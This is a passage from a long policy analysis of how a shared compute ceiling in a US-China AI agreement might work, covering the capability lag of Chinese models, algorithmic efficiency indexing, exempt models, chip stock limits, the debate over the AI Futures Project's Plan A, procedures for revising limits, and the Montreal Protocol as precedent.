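The best Chinese models are closer to the best American ones than the gap in chips might suggest. Epoch AI found that they trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI found that a later Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

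The lag may be shrinking in some fields. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and modify), on cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that both performed like leading closed models released four to seven months before them, whereas the lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. But when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, they found it far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

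Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the gap between the top American and Chinese models at only 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). This is compatible with a lag of several months, because a small difference in score can represent a lot of development. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of eight points since January 2026. That gap is around 5% of GPT-5's score of 150, but it corresponds to four months of progress.

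These lags are a useful check on the catch-up model. If the leader stopped improving, the trailing power in the model would need 1.3 years to reach it, because a tenfold gap would shrink sixfold a year. Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up only about six months into a real American pause. If its capacity doubled yearly, the trailing power would have to raise its efficiency about 26-fold a year to close a tenfold gap in seven months.

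That is within the range MIRI found for catch-up, and copying probably explains part of it. In early 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese company MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models to train MiniMax's own (Denain and Wu 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). A follower can copy at this pace only while the leader keeps producing better models. If a ceiling held the leader back, China would probably close the first part of the gap faster than in the model and the rest more slowly.

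### When the leader has better methods

Equal FLOP gives equal effective compute only if both sides have equally good algorithms and data. Suppose the trailing power learns of each improvement four to eight months late, the range that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives for the lag of open-weight models. If efficiency triples each year, then at equal FLOP a four-month delay would leave the trailing power with 1/3^(4/12), or about 1/1.4, of the leader's effective compute, and an eight-month delay would leave it with about 1/2.1. These figures may overstate the disadvantage, because China's lag in capability comes partly from having fewer chips rather than worse methods.

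Without a ceiling, the trailing power could make up for weaker methods by training a larger model, but at the ceiling it could not legally do so. If the ceiling were fixed, the trailing power would still reach every level of effective compute the leader reached, four or eight months later. If the ceiling fell exactly as fast as efficiency rose, the leader would stay at 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, and the trailing power would stay at 6.9 x 10^26 with a four-month lag or 4.8 x 10^26 with an eight-month lag. That gap would last until the trailing power learned of improvements sooner or made its own.

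A modest difference might not matter for most uses of AI, but Pilz and colleagues point out that a small advantage can bring large rewards when the goal is to beat an opponent, as in financial trading or a lawsuit. Governments would probably worry about cyberattacks for the same reason.

Secrecy could make the lag longer. OpenAI published details of the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think that new methods now spread mainly when employees change companies. But Chinese developers also make their own improvements. Moonshot AI claims in *Kimi K3* that a new architecture and better training methods and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, though the company has an obvious interest in reporting a high number.

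Secret methods also make it matter whose efficiency the index measures. Suppose the leader's efficiency rises 4x a year and the trailing power's 3x. If the index follows the leader, the ceiling falls 4x a year, and the trailing power reaches parity in FLOP after only 1.1 years. From then on, the trailing power's permitted effective compute shrinks by a quarter each year, because discoveries it has never seen lower the ceiling faster than its own efficiency rises. After three years at the ceiling, the best model it could legally train would have 42% of the effective compute it was allowed at parity.

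If the index instead covered only published methods and so rose 3x a year, the leader's effective compute would grow by a third each year. After three years it would be 2.4 times what the parties intended. An agency could solve both problems by publishing every method it counted in the index, but the leader would then have to give its secrets to its rival. Plan A already comes close to this by requiring companies to publish their AI research.

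### Models that predate the limit

The catch-up model covers what each power may train from now on, but the leader would also keep the models it had already trained. MIRI's agreement, for instance, exempts existing models from its ceiling.

Suppose the leader trains a model with 10^27 FLOP just before the ceiling starts to fall from that level. When the trailing power reaches parity 1.3 years later, the ceiling allows it only 2.4 x 10^26 FLOP, but algorithms are 4.1 times as efficient. Its effective compute is therefore 10^27 FLOP, exactly enough to match the leader's old model.

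This works only if everything goes right. If the trailing power's methods are eight months behind, it reaches 48% of the old model's effective compute. A twofold safety margin in the ceiling, as in the example based on Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal, would cut that to 24%. Under a fixed ceiling, rising efficiency would close the whole gap in about sixteen months. If the ceiling falls in step with efficiency, the trailing power never closes the gap, because lowering the ceiling cancels each year's efficiency gain.

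The problem is much larger if the exempt models are far above the ceiling. Grok 4 took an estimated 500 times the 10^24 FLOP that MIRI would allow. If efficiency tripled every year, developers under a fixed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP could match Grok 4 in 5.7 years, even ignoring algorithmic progress since its release. If the ceiling also fell 3x a year, they could never match it. Chinese companies have already trained models with more than 10^24 FLOP, so China would have parity in FLOP on the day it signed, yet under the falling ceiling it could never train a match for America's best existing models. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their agreement, but the exemption would preserve part of that lead.

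The parties could try to fix this in several ways, none of them easy:

- They could make the leader delete its strongest models. But a model is a file, and inspectors would struggle to prove that nobody had kept a copy.
- They could let the trailing power do one training run above the ceiling to match the best exempt model. This would add another model of a kind the ceiling was meant to prevent.
- The leader could let its rival use the exempt models over the internet. Pilz and colleagues note that this kind of access leaves the developer in control, so the leader could also switch it off.
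- The leader could publish the models. This would bring immediate parity, but it would also give them to everyone else, and nobody could take them back.

If the parties did none of these, the trailing power would have a strong reason to steal the models, since it could not legally build equally capable ones. Pilz and colleagues write that states, among others, may try to steal the most capable models from the companies that train them.

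### What the leader can do with its spare chips

A run ceiling lets the leader use its other chips for experiments and for running its existing models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At the chip speed MIRI assumes, a run of 10^27 FLOP over a hundred days would occupy about 117,000 of them, or 7%.

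Final training runs are a small part of what AI companies spend on research. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu put the share for final runs of released models at 9.6%. The shares at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%, measured over different periods in 2024 and 2025. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Even so, most of this research could continue under a run ceiling as long as no single model exceeded it.

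A falling ceiling would free still more chips. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025), Lee calculates how many runs are possible in a month, and expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP. A ceiling that started at 10^27 and fell 3x a year would reach that level after three and a half years. The Microsoft site could then train more than 200 models a month at the ceiling and keep the best training recipe. A rival whose largest site had a fourteenth of the capacity could train about sixteen a month.

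The leader might use these experiments to widen its advantage in methods. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a lead in compute compounds into a lead in algorithms, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and so find more improvements. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, since it competes with Chinese developers and the paper calls for tighter export controls. If the argument is right, a run ceiling would gradually produce the unequal efficiency growth described above, with the leader at 4x a year and the trailing power at 3x.

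There is some evidence that more chips would help less than Anthropic suggests. Barnett found that about half of the innovations behind two leading open models would have been possible under very strict compute limits. Followers may also need fewer experiments, because they can learn from the leader which ideas work. If so, Denain and Wu would expect companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

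Spare chips would also let the leader run more copies of its models. If both countries had equally good models and the United States had seven times as many chips, it could run roughly seven times as many copies on a task. Pilz and colleagues expect that large developers could still use this advantage for defence when their models were no longer much better than anyone else's, for example by running more or faster copies of a model that looks for cyberattacks. If the copies could do AI research, the country with more chips would also improve its algorithms faster.

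### Shrinking the stock of chips

Only a stock ceiling would limit these other uses. If efficiency tripled every year, the parties would have to lower a country's chip limit by two thirds every year to keep its total effective compute constant.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock of AI compute at around 20 million H100-equivalents. If the American and Chinese shares are 72% and 10%, the United States has about 14.4 million and China about two million. Suppose both face the same limit, which starts at the American level and falls by two thirds each year, while China's stock doubles yearly. The two countries reach parity after 1.1 years at about 4.3 million each, and the United States has given up about ten million H100-equivalents by then. That hardware would be worth over $300 billion at the 2025 price given by Scher and colleagues, about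 $500,000 for sixteen H100s, though newer chips cost less for the same performance. From then on, China would also have to give up two thirds of its chips each year.

If the parties instead cut each country's stock by the same percentage, the United States would keep its sevenfold advantage no matter how far the limit fell.

Waiting for chips to wear out would be too slow, even if production stopped and a fifth of the existing chips failed each year. Owners would have to retire working chips, and manufacturers would have to stop adding new ones. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is now growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Inspectors would also have to see the retired chips destroyed or guard them indefinitely, because a country could plug stored chips back in and recover its old capacity within weeks.

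The cuts would affect everyone who uses AI, since the same chips train models and run them. Unless the compute needed to run a model also fell threefold each year, companies would have to reduce the services they offered.

A fixed stock limit at the American level would avoid the destruction. The United States would stop adding to its total, and China would reach the same number of chips in 2.8 years if its stock doubled annually. But total effective compute would still triple each year in the United States. In China it would grow sixfold a year until its stock reached the limit, then threefold.

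## Why the leading and the trailing power would want different rules

A common ceiling that lets China catch up also ends the American lead, so the two governments would have reason to dispute every number in the rule. If each cared mainly about its position relative to the other, then under the catch-up model they would probably ask for roughly the following.

| Term | Leading power would prefer | Trailing power would prefer |
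|---|---|---|
| Starting level | At or above its own largest run | Near its own largest run |
| Efficiency index | A low estimate that covers only published methods | A high estimate until it reaches the ceiling, then a low one |
| Increases | Large steps at short notice | Small steps on a published schedule |
| Existing models | It keeps them | Access to them, or one run above the ceiling to match them |
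| Distilled models | Count the teacher's compute | Count only the new model's compute |
| Limits on chips | Equal percentage cuts | Equal totals |

The trailing power's choice of starting level is harder than it appears in the table. Suppose it can train with 10^26 FLOP and doubles that every year, while the leader keeps a model that it trained with 10^27. A fixed ceiling of 10^26 limits both countries' new models to compute the trailing power already has, but the trailing power then needs 2.1 years of threefold annual efficiency gains to match the leader's old model. If the ceiling starts at 10^27 instead, the trailing power can match that model after 1.3 years because its training runs also keep growing, though by then the leader will have trained better models. A government that most feared the models the United States already has might prefer the higher ceiling.

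Both sides would also choose estimates of algorithmic progress that suit them. While the trailing power is below a falling ceiling, cuts don't constrain it, and they bring the limit closer to what it can already do. It could cite MIRI's median catch-up rate of 16x a year, and the leader could cite the older estimate of 3x. If the parties adopted 16x and the true rate was 3x, the trailing power in the model would reach parity after eight months instead of fifteen. Both countries' new models would then be limited to about a third of the effective compute that the leader had at signing. After that, further cuts would hurt both countries, so the trailing power would probably prefer the lower estimate too.

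The rule on distilled models matters because followers gain more from copying than leaders do. Aguirre proposes counting the teacher model's compute. Under that rule, a Chinese developer who trained a small model on the output of an American model that exceeded the ceiling would exceed it too.

### The case for keeping a lead

Anthropic defends the American lead on safety grounds. It wants the US government to tighten export controls and stop Chinese companies from copying American models, and thinks this could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that in a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but expects the talks to go best while the United States is far ahead.

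A ceiling could preserve a lead of that size. If the ceiling doubles each year along with the trailing power's capacity, the gap in the catch-up model stays tenfold. Both countries' effective compute then grows sixfold a year, so the trailing power stays about fifteen months behind the leader for as long as the agreement lasts. A government that shared Anthropic's aim would therefore want the ceiling to rise at least as fast as China's capacity.

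In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress and for global cooperation. This fits with Anthropic's earlier argument if a country can use its lead to be cautious. A country eighteen months ahead can slow down for six months and still be first. But the American lead would shrink with every month of restraint that China didn't share, and Chinese leaders would have little reason to share it if doing so kept them eighteen months behind.

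### If China expected to overtake

Each side's preferences depend on where it expects to be later in the agreement. Suppose that without a ceiling, China's largest training run would grow fivefold a year and America's threefold. China would close a tenfold gap in 4.5 years and then pull ahead. Under a fixed ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, it would draw level after 1.4 years but could not legally pull ahead.

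If Chinese leaders believed that forecast, they would expect to give up a future lead in exchange for an early tie by accepting the ceiling. They might prefer no agreement, or one that expired soon after they drew level. The United States would have reason to ask for the terms in the right-hand column of the table, including small increases and equal chip totals, while it still had enough of a lead to bargain with.

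China could also expect its factories and electricity supply to put it ahead in hardware while it stays behind in methods. It would then want a compute ceiling that rises over time and a requirement that everyone publish their research. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a US-China deal, includes something close to this.

### The dispute over Plan A

Plan A argues that China would accept a deal under which both countries advance together, because it would lose without one. In its scenario, the United States has a large lead in both models and chips by 2029, and the advantage in chips keeps widening the gap in models.

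*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China would act like a trailing power. The essay puts American models perhaps eight months ahead, but says China leads in the production of electric cars, batteries, solar panels, industrial robots, electricity and much else. It argues that the gap in AI might shrink, and that even if it lasted, AI might not develop fast enough for an eight-month lead to be decisive. If AI did develop that fast, Chinese leaders might not see defeat coming. A confident, rising power would have to change its outlook within a few years to accept "one of the most invasive deals in world history".

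The Plan A author conceded that if China catches up, or doesn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, this "significantly undermines" the case for China wanting a deal. But the United States would then be more likely to want one, because the side falling behind generally has more reason to. The critic accepted this point. However, fear of losing can't easily bring both countries into a deal at once. For both to want one, they would have to fear the AI itself, or be so unsure of the outcome that each thought it might lose.

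Evidence about what China expects is mixed. Anthropic cites executives at top Chinese AI companies who worry that a chip shortage will leave them further behind. The US broadcaster VOA reported in October 2026 that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A month later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips even though it could buy them under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He attributed this to China's efforts to develop its own chips, though he thinks it is probably many years behind in doing so. A government that expected a chip shortage to be disastrous would presumably buy all it could get. But Bessent was defending American policy, and China may not want to depend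 on a supplier that can cut it off.

Plan A might also fail in Washington. To attract China, it offers access to algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up, and a place near the frontier. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that these are the concessions most likely to make American politicians reject it. But a deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look like containment to Beijing. Better inspections wouldn't help, because they show whether the parties are keeping a deal but don't make it more attractive.

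Friedman also objects to what he calls an "awakening" theory, in which the Chinese Communist Party will want a deal once it sees how powerful AI will be. Its leaders might understand that and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to an international system that exposed their research and constrained their armed forces. An American president could not simply order the plan into effect, because private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

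Plan A doesn't claim to be politically likely. According to Friedman, individual authors put the chance of it happening at between 3% and 15%, and their analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. A Semafor columnist compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo told him that the goal was careful analysis, not persuasion.

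China might even benefit from staying out. A commenter on *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that if the United States adopted Plan A's rules alone, China could learn from everything American companies published, then build the designs American regulators had rejected as too dangerous.

Friedman would begin with narrower steps, such as advance notifications, limited inspections of civilian data centres and a conditional relaxation of export controls. Unlike a shared ceiling, these would let the leading power offer small, reversible concessions in return for Chinese cooperation.

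### Who gains if the agreement ends

Either country might abandon a ceiling after a few years. Suppose the leader starts with a tenfold advantage, both countries can double their largest run every year, the ceiling starts at 10^27 FLOP, and the agreement collapses after three years.

| Ceiling | Limit after three years, in FLOP | Leader's advantage in legal runs | Leader's advantage after the collapse |
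|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 3x a year | 3.7 x 10^25 | None | Tenfold |
| Fixed | 10^27 | 1.25-fold | Tenfold |
| Rises 2x a year | 8 x 10^27 | Tenfold | Tenfold |

If the agreement collapses, the trailing power loses more under a falling ceiling than under a rising one, where it has no parity to lose. The falling ceiling gives it parity only by stopping the leader from using more of its chips to train one model. On the day the agreement ends, the leader can train with 216 times the old limit and the trailing power with about 22 times. The leader's threat to leave is therefore strongest under the rule that looks most generous to its rival, which would give China a good reason to demand a stock ceiling as well.

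This assumes that the leader keeps adding chips it can't use for bigger runs, perhaps because it needs them to serve customers. If it stopped adding them on signing day, its advantage after three years would be only 1.25-fold under any of these ceilings.

Plan A has a different weakness, which is that it holds back software while hardware grows. Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, describes the danger. In the scenario, software progress pauses from about 2030, but the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and a further 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have lasted a year without the deal would last about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and a day or less if it broke down in 2040. Companies would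 also have published methods that nobody was allowed to use, and a country that broke the deal could adopt them all at once.

How much this matters depends on how bad things would have been without a deal. Davidson considers it a minor drawback for someone who thinks an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone. But for someone who puts the risk at 10%, because a shortage of compute would probably prevent an explosion, Plan A could create the danger it is supposed to avoid.

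If the agreement collapsed, China would be much stronger than it was before the deal. In the scenario Davidson describes, the United States has 80% of world compute before the deal and China has 8%, while in 2040 they have 35% and 20%. If the total grew ten-thousandfold, American compute would grow about 4,400-fold and Chinese compute 25,000-fold. China would also have caught up in algorithms. Davidson worries that China could then win a race to superintelligence, and would like versions of the plan that stay closer to today's balance of power. A rising ceiling would therefore favour the trailing power in a collapse if the agreement had also given it a larger share of the chips, as Plan A does. Otherwise, the leader would keep its advantage.

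The plan's answer is the threat of mutual destruction, but Davidson doubts that either side would destroy the other's data centres. In nuclear deterrence, neither country strikes first because the other would strike back. Likewise, a country that caught its rival cheating would not attack the rival's data centres, because it would then lose its own.

Under Plan A, each country keeps some chips in storage, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. These reserves would survive mutual destruction, but China would then drop from more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much. The threat of destruction would therefore deter China from cheating more than it would deter the United States, and China would presumably ask for equal reserves. But the critic in *Is it Actually a Deal?* thinks China might trigger the destruction deliberately if its economy depended less on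 AI chips than America's did.

Davidson leans toward doing the reverse of Plan A at first, by halting hardware growth and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. If this proved too dangerous, governments could add chips later, but they would find it very hard to destroy chips they had already built. He accepts that gains from more compute are probably safer than gains from new software, since large models can reason in a form people can read. Software improvements are also more likely to leak to secret projects.

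This would be a much worse offer for the trailing power. Freezing the pre-deal shares would leave China with a tenth of America's compute for as long as the halt lasted, and it could catch up only through better methods. If the agreement then collapsed, China would be no closer in hardware than when it signed.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

Neither government has proposed a ceiling indexed to algorithmic efficiency or safety. Their talks have been about sharing information. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls this the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred name for the technology, while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"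 dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be before one side told the other.

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who also run the trade talks, lead the dialogue. They had held a first session by late September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, and planned another before the end of November. In a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

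Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what the guardrails would require or when the two countries would negotiate them, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* described no major breakthrough.

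Trump's announcement was a change of tone. Arab News' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that before the September summit, he had written that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too. Even in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it. Other Americans want much stronger limits. VOA also quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, who called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

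American chip policy still aims to keep the lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports both Trump's remark that "Whoever wins SI wins" and the view of Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

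China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in a fairer system of AI governance, its spokesman Guo Jiakun said in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. According to Friedman, official Chinese policy supports international work on AI safety but also insists on sovereignty, home-grown technology and "development rights", the idea that every country is entitled to develop. A falling ceiling would be hard to reconcile with that right, because it could stop China from ever matching the models the United States already had.

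Some American experts would ask China to concede more than the United States. McGuire wants an agreement that places "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, oppose even trying to negotiate such constraints. They want technical experts to exchange information on testing and safeguards, without concessions from either side or discussion of export controls. They think China would see American pressure to restrict its open-source models as an attempt to hold back its industry, and China would probably suspect the same of a compute ceiling proposed by the leading power.

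Plan A would also require the United States to reverse its policy on where companies build data centres. The plan puts American data centres in Mongolia, but according to KJZZ, Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build them abroad.

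## Whether a rule for moving the ceiling could be agreed

Signing an agreement would settle only the first ceiling. Because algorithms would keep improving and safety research might succeed or stall, the two governments would have to keep choosing new limits while wanting different ones. They could calculate each limit with a formula, leave it to experts, put it to a vote of member states, or negotiate every change separately.

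### Four ways to decide

With an automatic formula, the parties argue over the rule before they sign. They might agree to divide the starting limit by the efficiency index, *A*, and to recalculate it every six months. After that, a government that dislikes the result can only dispute the data or withdraw. If efficiency triples each year, permitted effective compute rises 73% between recalculations.

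A formula can also be wrong. If the parties wrote a mistaken value of *k*, the capability gained from extra compute, into a treaty, they would be stuck with it. They could add an escape clause for cases where the formula plainly fails, but they would still need one of the other procedures to decide when the clause applies.

Experts could consider things a formula leaves out, such as a new software tool that makes every existing model more capable. They could also act quickly. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researchers Heim and Koessler, who argue for revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, it rises about 20% in two months, and if it grows 16x a year, it rises about 59%. Whether anyone can block the experts depends on who appoints them. If each government names half the panel and the members vote along national lines, either government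 can still block a change. An odd number of members would prevent ties, but the two governments would then fight over the last seat.

Domestic laws avoid this problem. The EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, each gave one office or official the job of revising a compute threshold. If the office decides badly, lawmakers can change the law, but no legislature above the United States and China could do the same for a rule between them.

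A vote of states takes longer, because governments need notice of a proposal and time to prepare for its effects. In a treaty with two members, any voting rule that protects both must give each a veto. With more members, a majority could outvote the United States, China or both, and neither is likely to accept that. Weighting votes by compute wouldn't help. If the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China 10%, requiring two thirds of the compute in favour would give a veto to the United States but not to China.

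Case-by-case bargaining needs no special institutions or procedures. The leaders can settle a dispute in one phone call or leave it unsettled for years, and the result depends on what each can offer or threaten.

| Procedure | Who can block a change | How fast it acts | If the parties disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Nobody who stays in and accepts the data | As often as data arrive | The calculated limit applies |
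| Expert body | Enough members to prevent a majority | Weeks or months | The treaty's default applies |
| Vote of states | Either power, if both must consent | Usually a year or more | The treaty's default applies |
| Bargaining | Either power | Days, or never | The stronger threat wins, or nothing changes |

The existing drafts combine different ways of changing the ceiling. In MIRI's agreement, experts propose changes and two powers can veto them. In Dalrymple's proposal, thresholds rise on a schedule unless a board votes them down.

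### Who benefits from a deadlock

Most of these procedures can end in deadlock, so the treaty has to define what happens to the ceiling in the meantime. If the ceiling stays fixed, permitted capability still rises, because the same number of FLOP is enough to train a stronger model every year. A veto over raising the ceiling therefore favours caution, but a government that wants looser limits can get them by vetoing every cut, without persuading anyone else.

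The table below shows how much permitted effective compute would grow during a two-year deadlock under three possible defaults.

| Default during the deadlock | Efficiency grows 3x a year | Efficiency grows 16x a year |
|---|---|---|
| The ceiling stays where it is | 9-fold | 256-fold |
| The ceiling falls 3x a year | No growth | 28-fold |
| The ceiling rises 0.1% a day | 19-fold | About 530-fold |

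If the ceiling falls by default, the government that wants it higher needs the other's consent, and a refusal keeps the limits tight. But if research slowed so much that algorithmic efficiency stopped growing, a ceiling that kept falling threefold a year would cut permitted effective compute to a ninth of its original level after two years, and one government could block a correction.

A stricter treaty could let either power lower the ceiling alone but require both to raise it. But cuts help a trailing power that is still below the ceiling, so China would have a reason to make them even if nothing had become more dangerous. The parties could limit this abuse by allowing each power to, for example, no more than halve the ceiling each year. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, however, permitted effective compute would still grow by half annually even with the largest cut allowed.

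In MIRI's draft, emergency changes lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them. Deadlock would be much safer if an emergency cut instead stood until both powers voted to lift it. But this would also give the agency's head a great deal of power, and whichever country expected that person to be unsympathetic would probably refuse to sign.

### Plan A's missing procedure

Plan A describes how the United States and China would inspect each other's chips and how each could destroy the other's data centres, but it does not explain how they would decide what to allow on those chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes this its first objection, using an example from the scenario.

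In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI keep learning after its release. Continual learning would be worth a lot of money, but it would also undermine the safety cases of the time, which rely on studying a model before release, and it could help secret projects. Since all research is public, people around the world notice at once. Chinese regulators think the work is acceptable, while American regulators and independent risk assessors want to ban it. The dispute reaches the US president, who calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, make threats and yell, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. Regulators then work out the details.

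The scenario concludes from this that, in general, countries will ban a training practice when most of them, weighted by "bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. The critic argues that governments make agreements precisely to avoid contests of bargaining power. The dispute system of the World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, is meant to produce different results from those of raw power. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", since a failed negotiation under Plan A could end with each country wrecking a large part of the other's economy.

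The gap would be hard to fill, because any tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would tend to be unacceptable in Beijing, and vice versa. The critic also sees no reason why decisions weighted by power should be wise. In the scenario, governments pause at the right time and restrict the right research, but nothing in the decision process makes that likely.

Kokotajlo replied that he and his co-authors had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. He thinks that even without one, a world with open research and mutual vulnerability, where countries muddle through case by case, would be a significant improvement on the present. The critic answered that the lack of structure would keep governments from signing, because they would be accepting a definite danger, that a rival could cripple their economy, to reduce a vaguer one. The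 critic also argued that the threat of destruction would work less well than nuclear deterrence, because radar can detect a missile launch, while governments would have to judge whether AI had become dangerous from the opinions of experts who often disagree.

Kokotajlo is probably right that having an agreement already in place would be better than today's situation. Without one, the Chinese company could keep its discovery secret, and no president would know to call. But this doesn't answer the critic's point about getting governments to sign. The WTO is also a less reassuring model than it seems, because a powerful country can disable a procedure without leaving the agreement. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, the body could no longer hear cases.

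No formula for moving a compute ceiling would have settled the continual-learning dispute either, because the danger came from a change in method, not from the number of FLOP. Some disputes will always go to the leaders, but a treaty could at least specify whether the company may continue while they argue, which the scenario's example leaves open. If the work must stop until both governments approve it, the American president can wait and the Chinese president can't. If it may continue until both agree on a ban, the reverse is true.

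### What existing rules have done

Governments have been moving numerical limits for decades. Four cases resemble a moving compute ceiling in different ways.

| Limit | What it measures | Who moves it | How often | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Tonnes, weighted by damage to ozone | Member states | At seven meetings since 1990 | Mostly down |
| US computer exports | Speed of a single machine | The US president | Seven times from 1993 to 2002 | Up almost a thousandfold |
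| EU AI Act | Training compute of a model | The European Commission | Never | France and Germany want it raised |
| Southern bluefin tuna | Tonnes caught a year | Member states, guided by a formula | Set every three years | Level or up since 2018 |

### Ozone: binding votes and a default that tightened

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Each country's total is the sum of each chemical's tonnage times its ozone-depleting potential, much as effective compute is FLOP times algorithmic efficiency. The current text of the protocol's *Article 2*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, lets member states adjust both the potentials and the limits.

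The members base these changes on regular expert assessments. A proposal must reach every member at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The members first try for consensus. If that fails, they can vote, and a change needs two thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The result binds every member, including those who voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the members receive formal notice. This procedure applies only to chemicals that the treaty already covers. Adding a new one requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

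The double majority replaced the original treaty's requirement of support from countries with at least half of total consumption, as UNEP records in its text of the 1990 London Amendment. The earlier rule had favoured the big industrial economies. The new one protected developing and rich countries from being outvoted by each other.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) also set a cautious default. It scheduled a cut in CFCs to half their 1986 level, which would take effect unless two thirds of the members voting, representing at least two thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise.

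Members have used the adjustment procedure often. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes from seven meetings, five of them in the 1990s. Most of the changes made the limits stricter. In 1995, for instance, members lowered a figure in the cap on HCFCs, which had replaced many CFCs, from 3.1 to 2.8, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. Countries have mostly obeyed the limits. The best-known breach involved CFC-11, whose emissions rose after 2012 although production was supposed to have ended worldwide by 2010. Scientists detected the increase in the atmosphere and traced much of it to eastern China.

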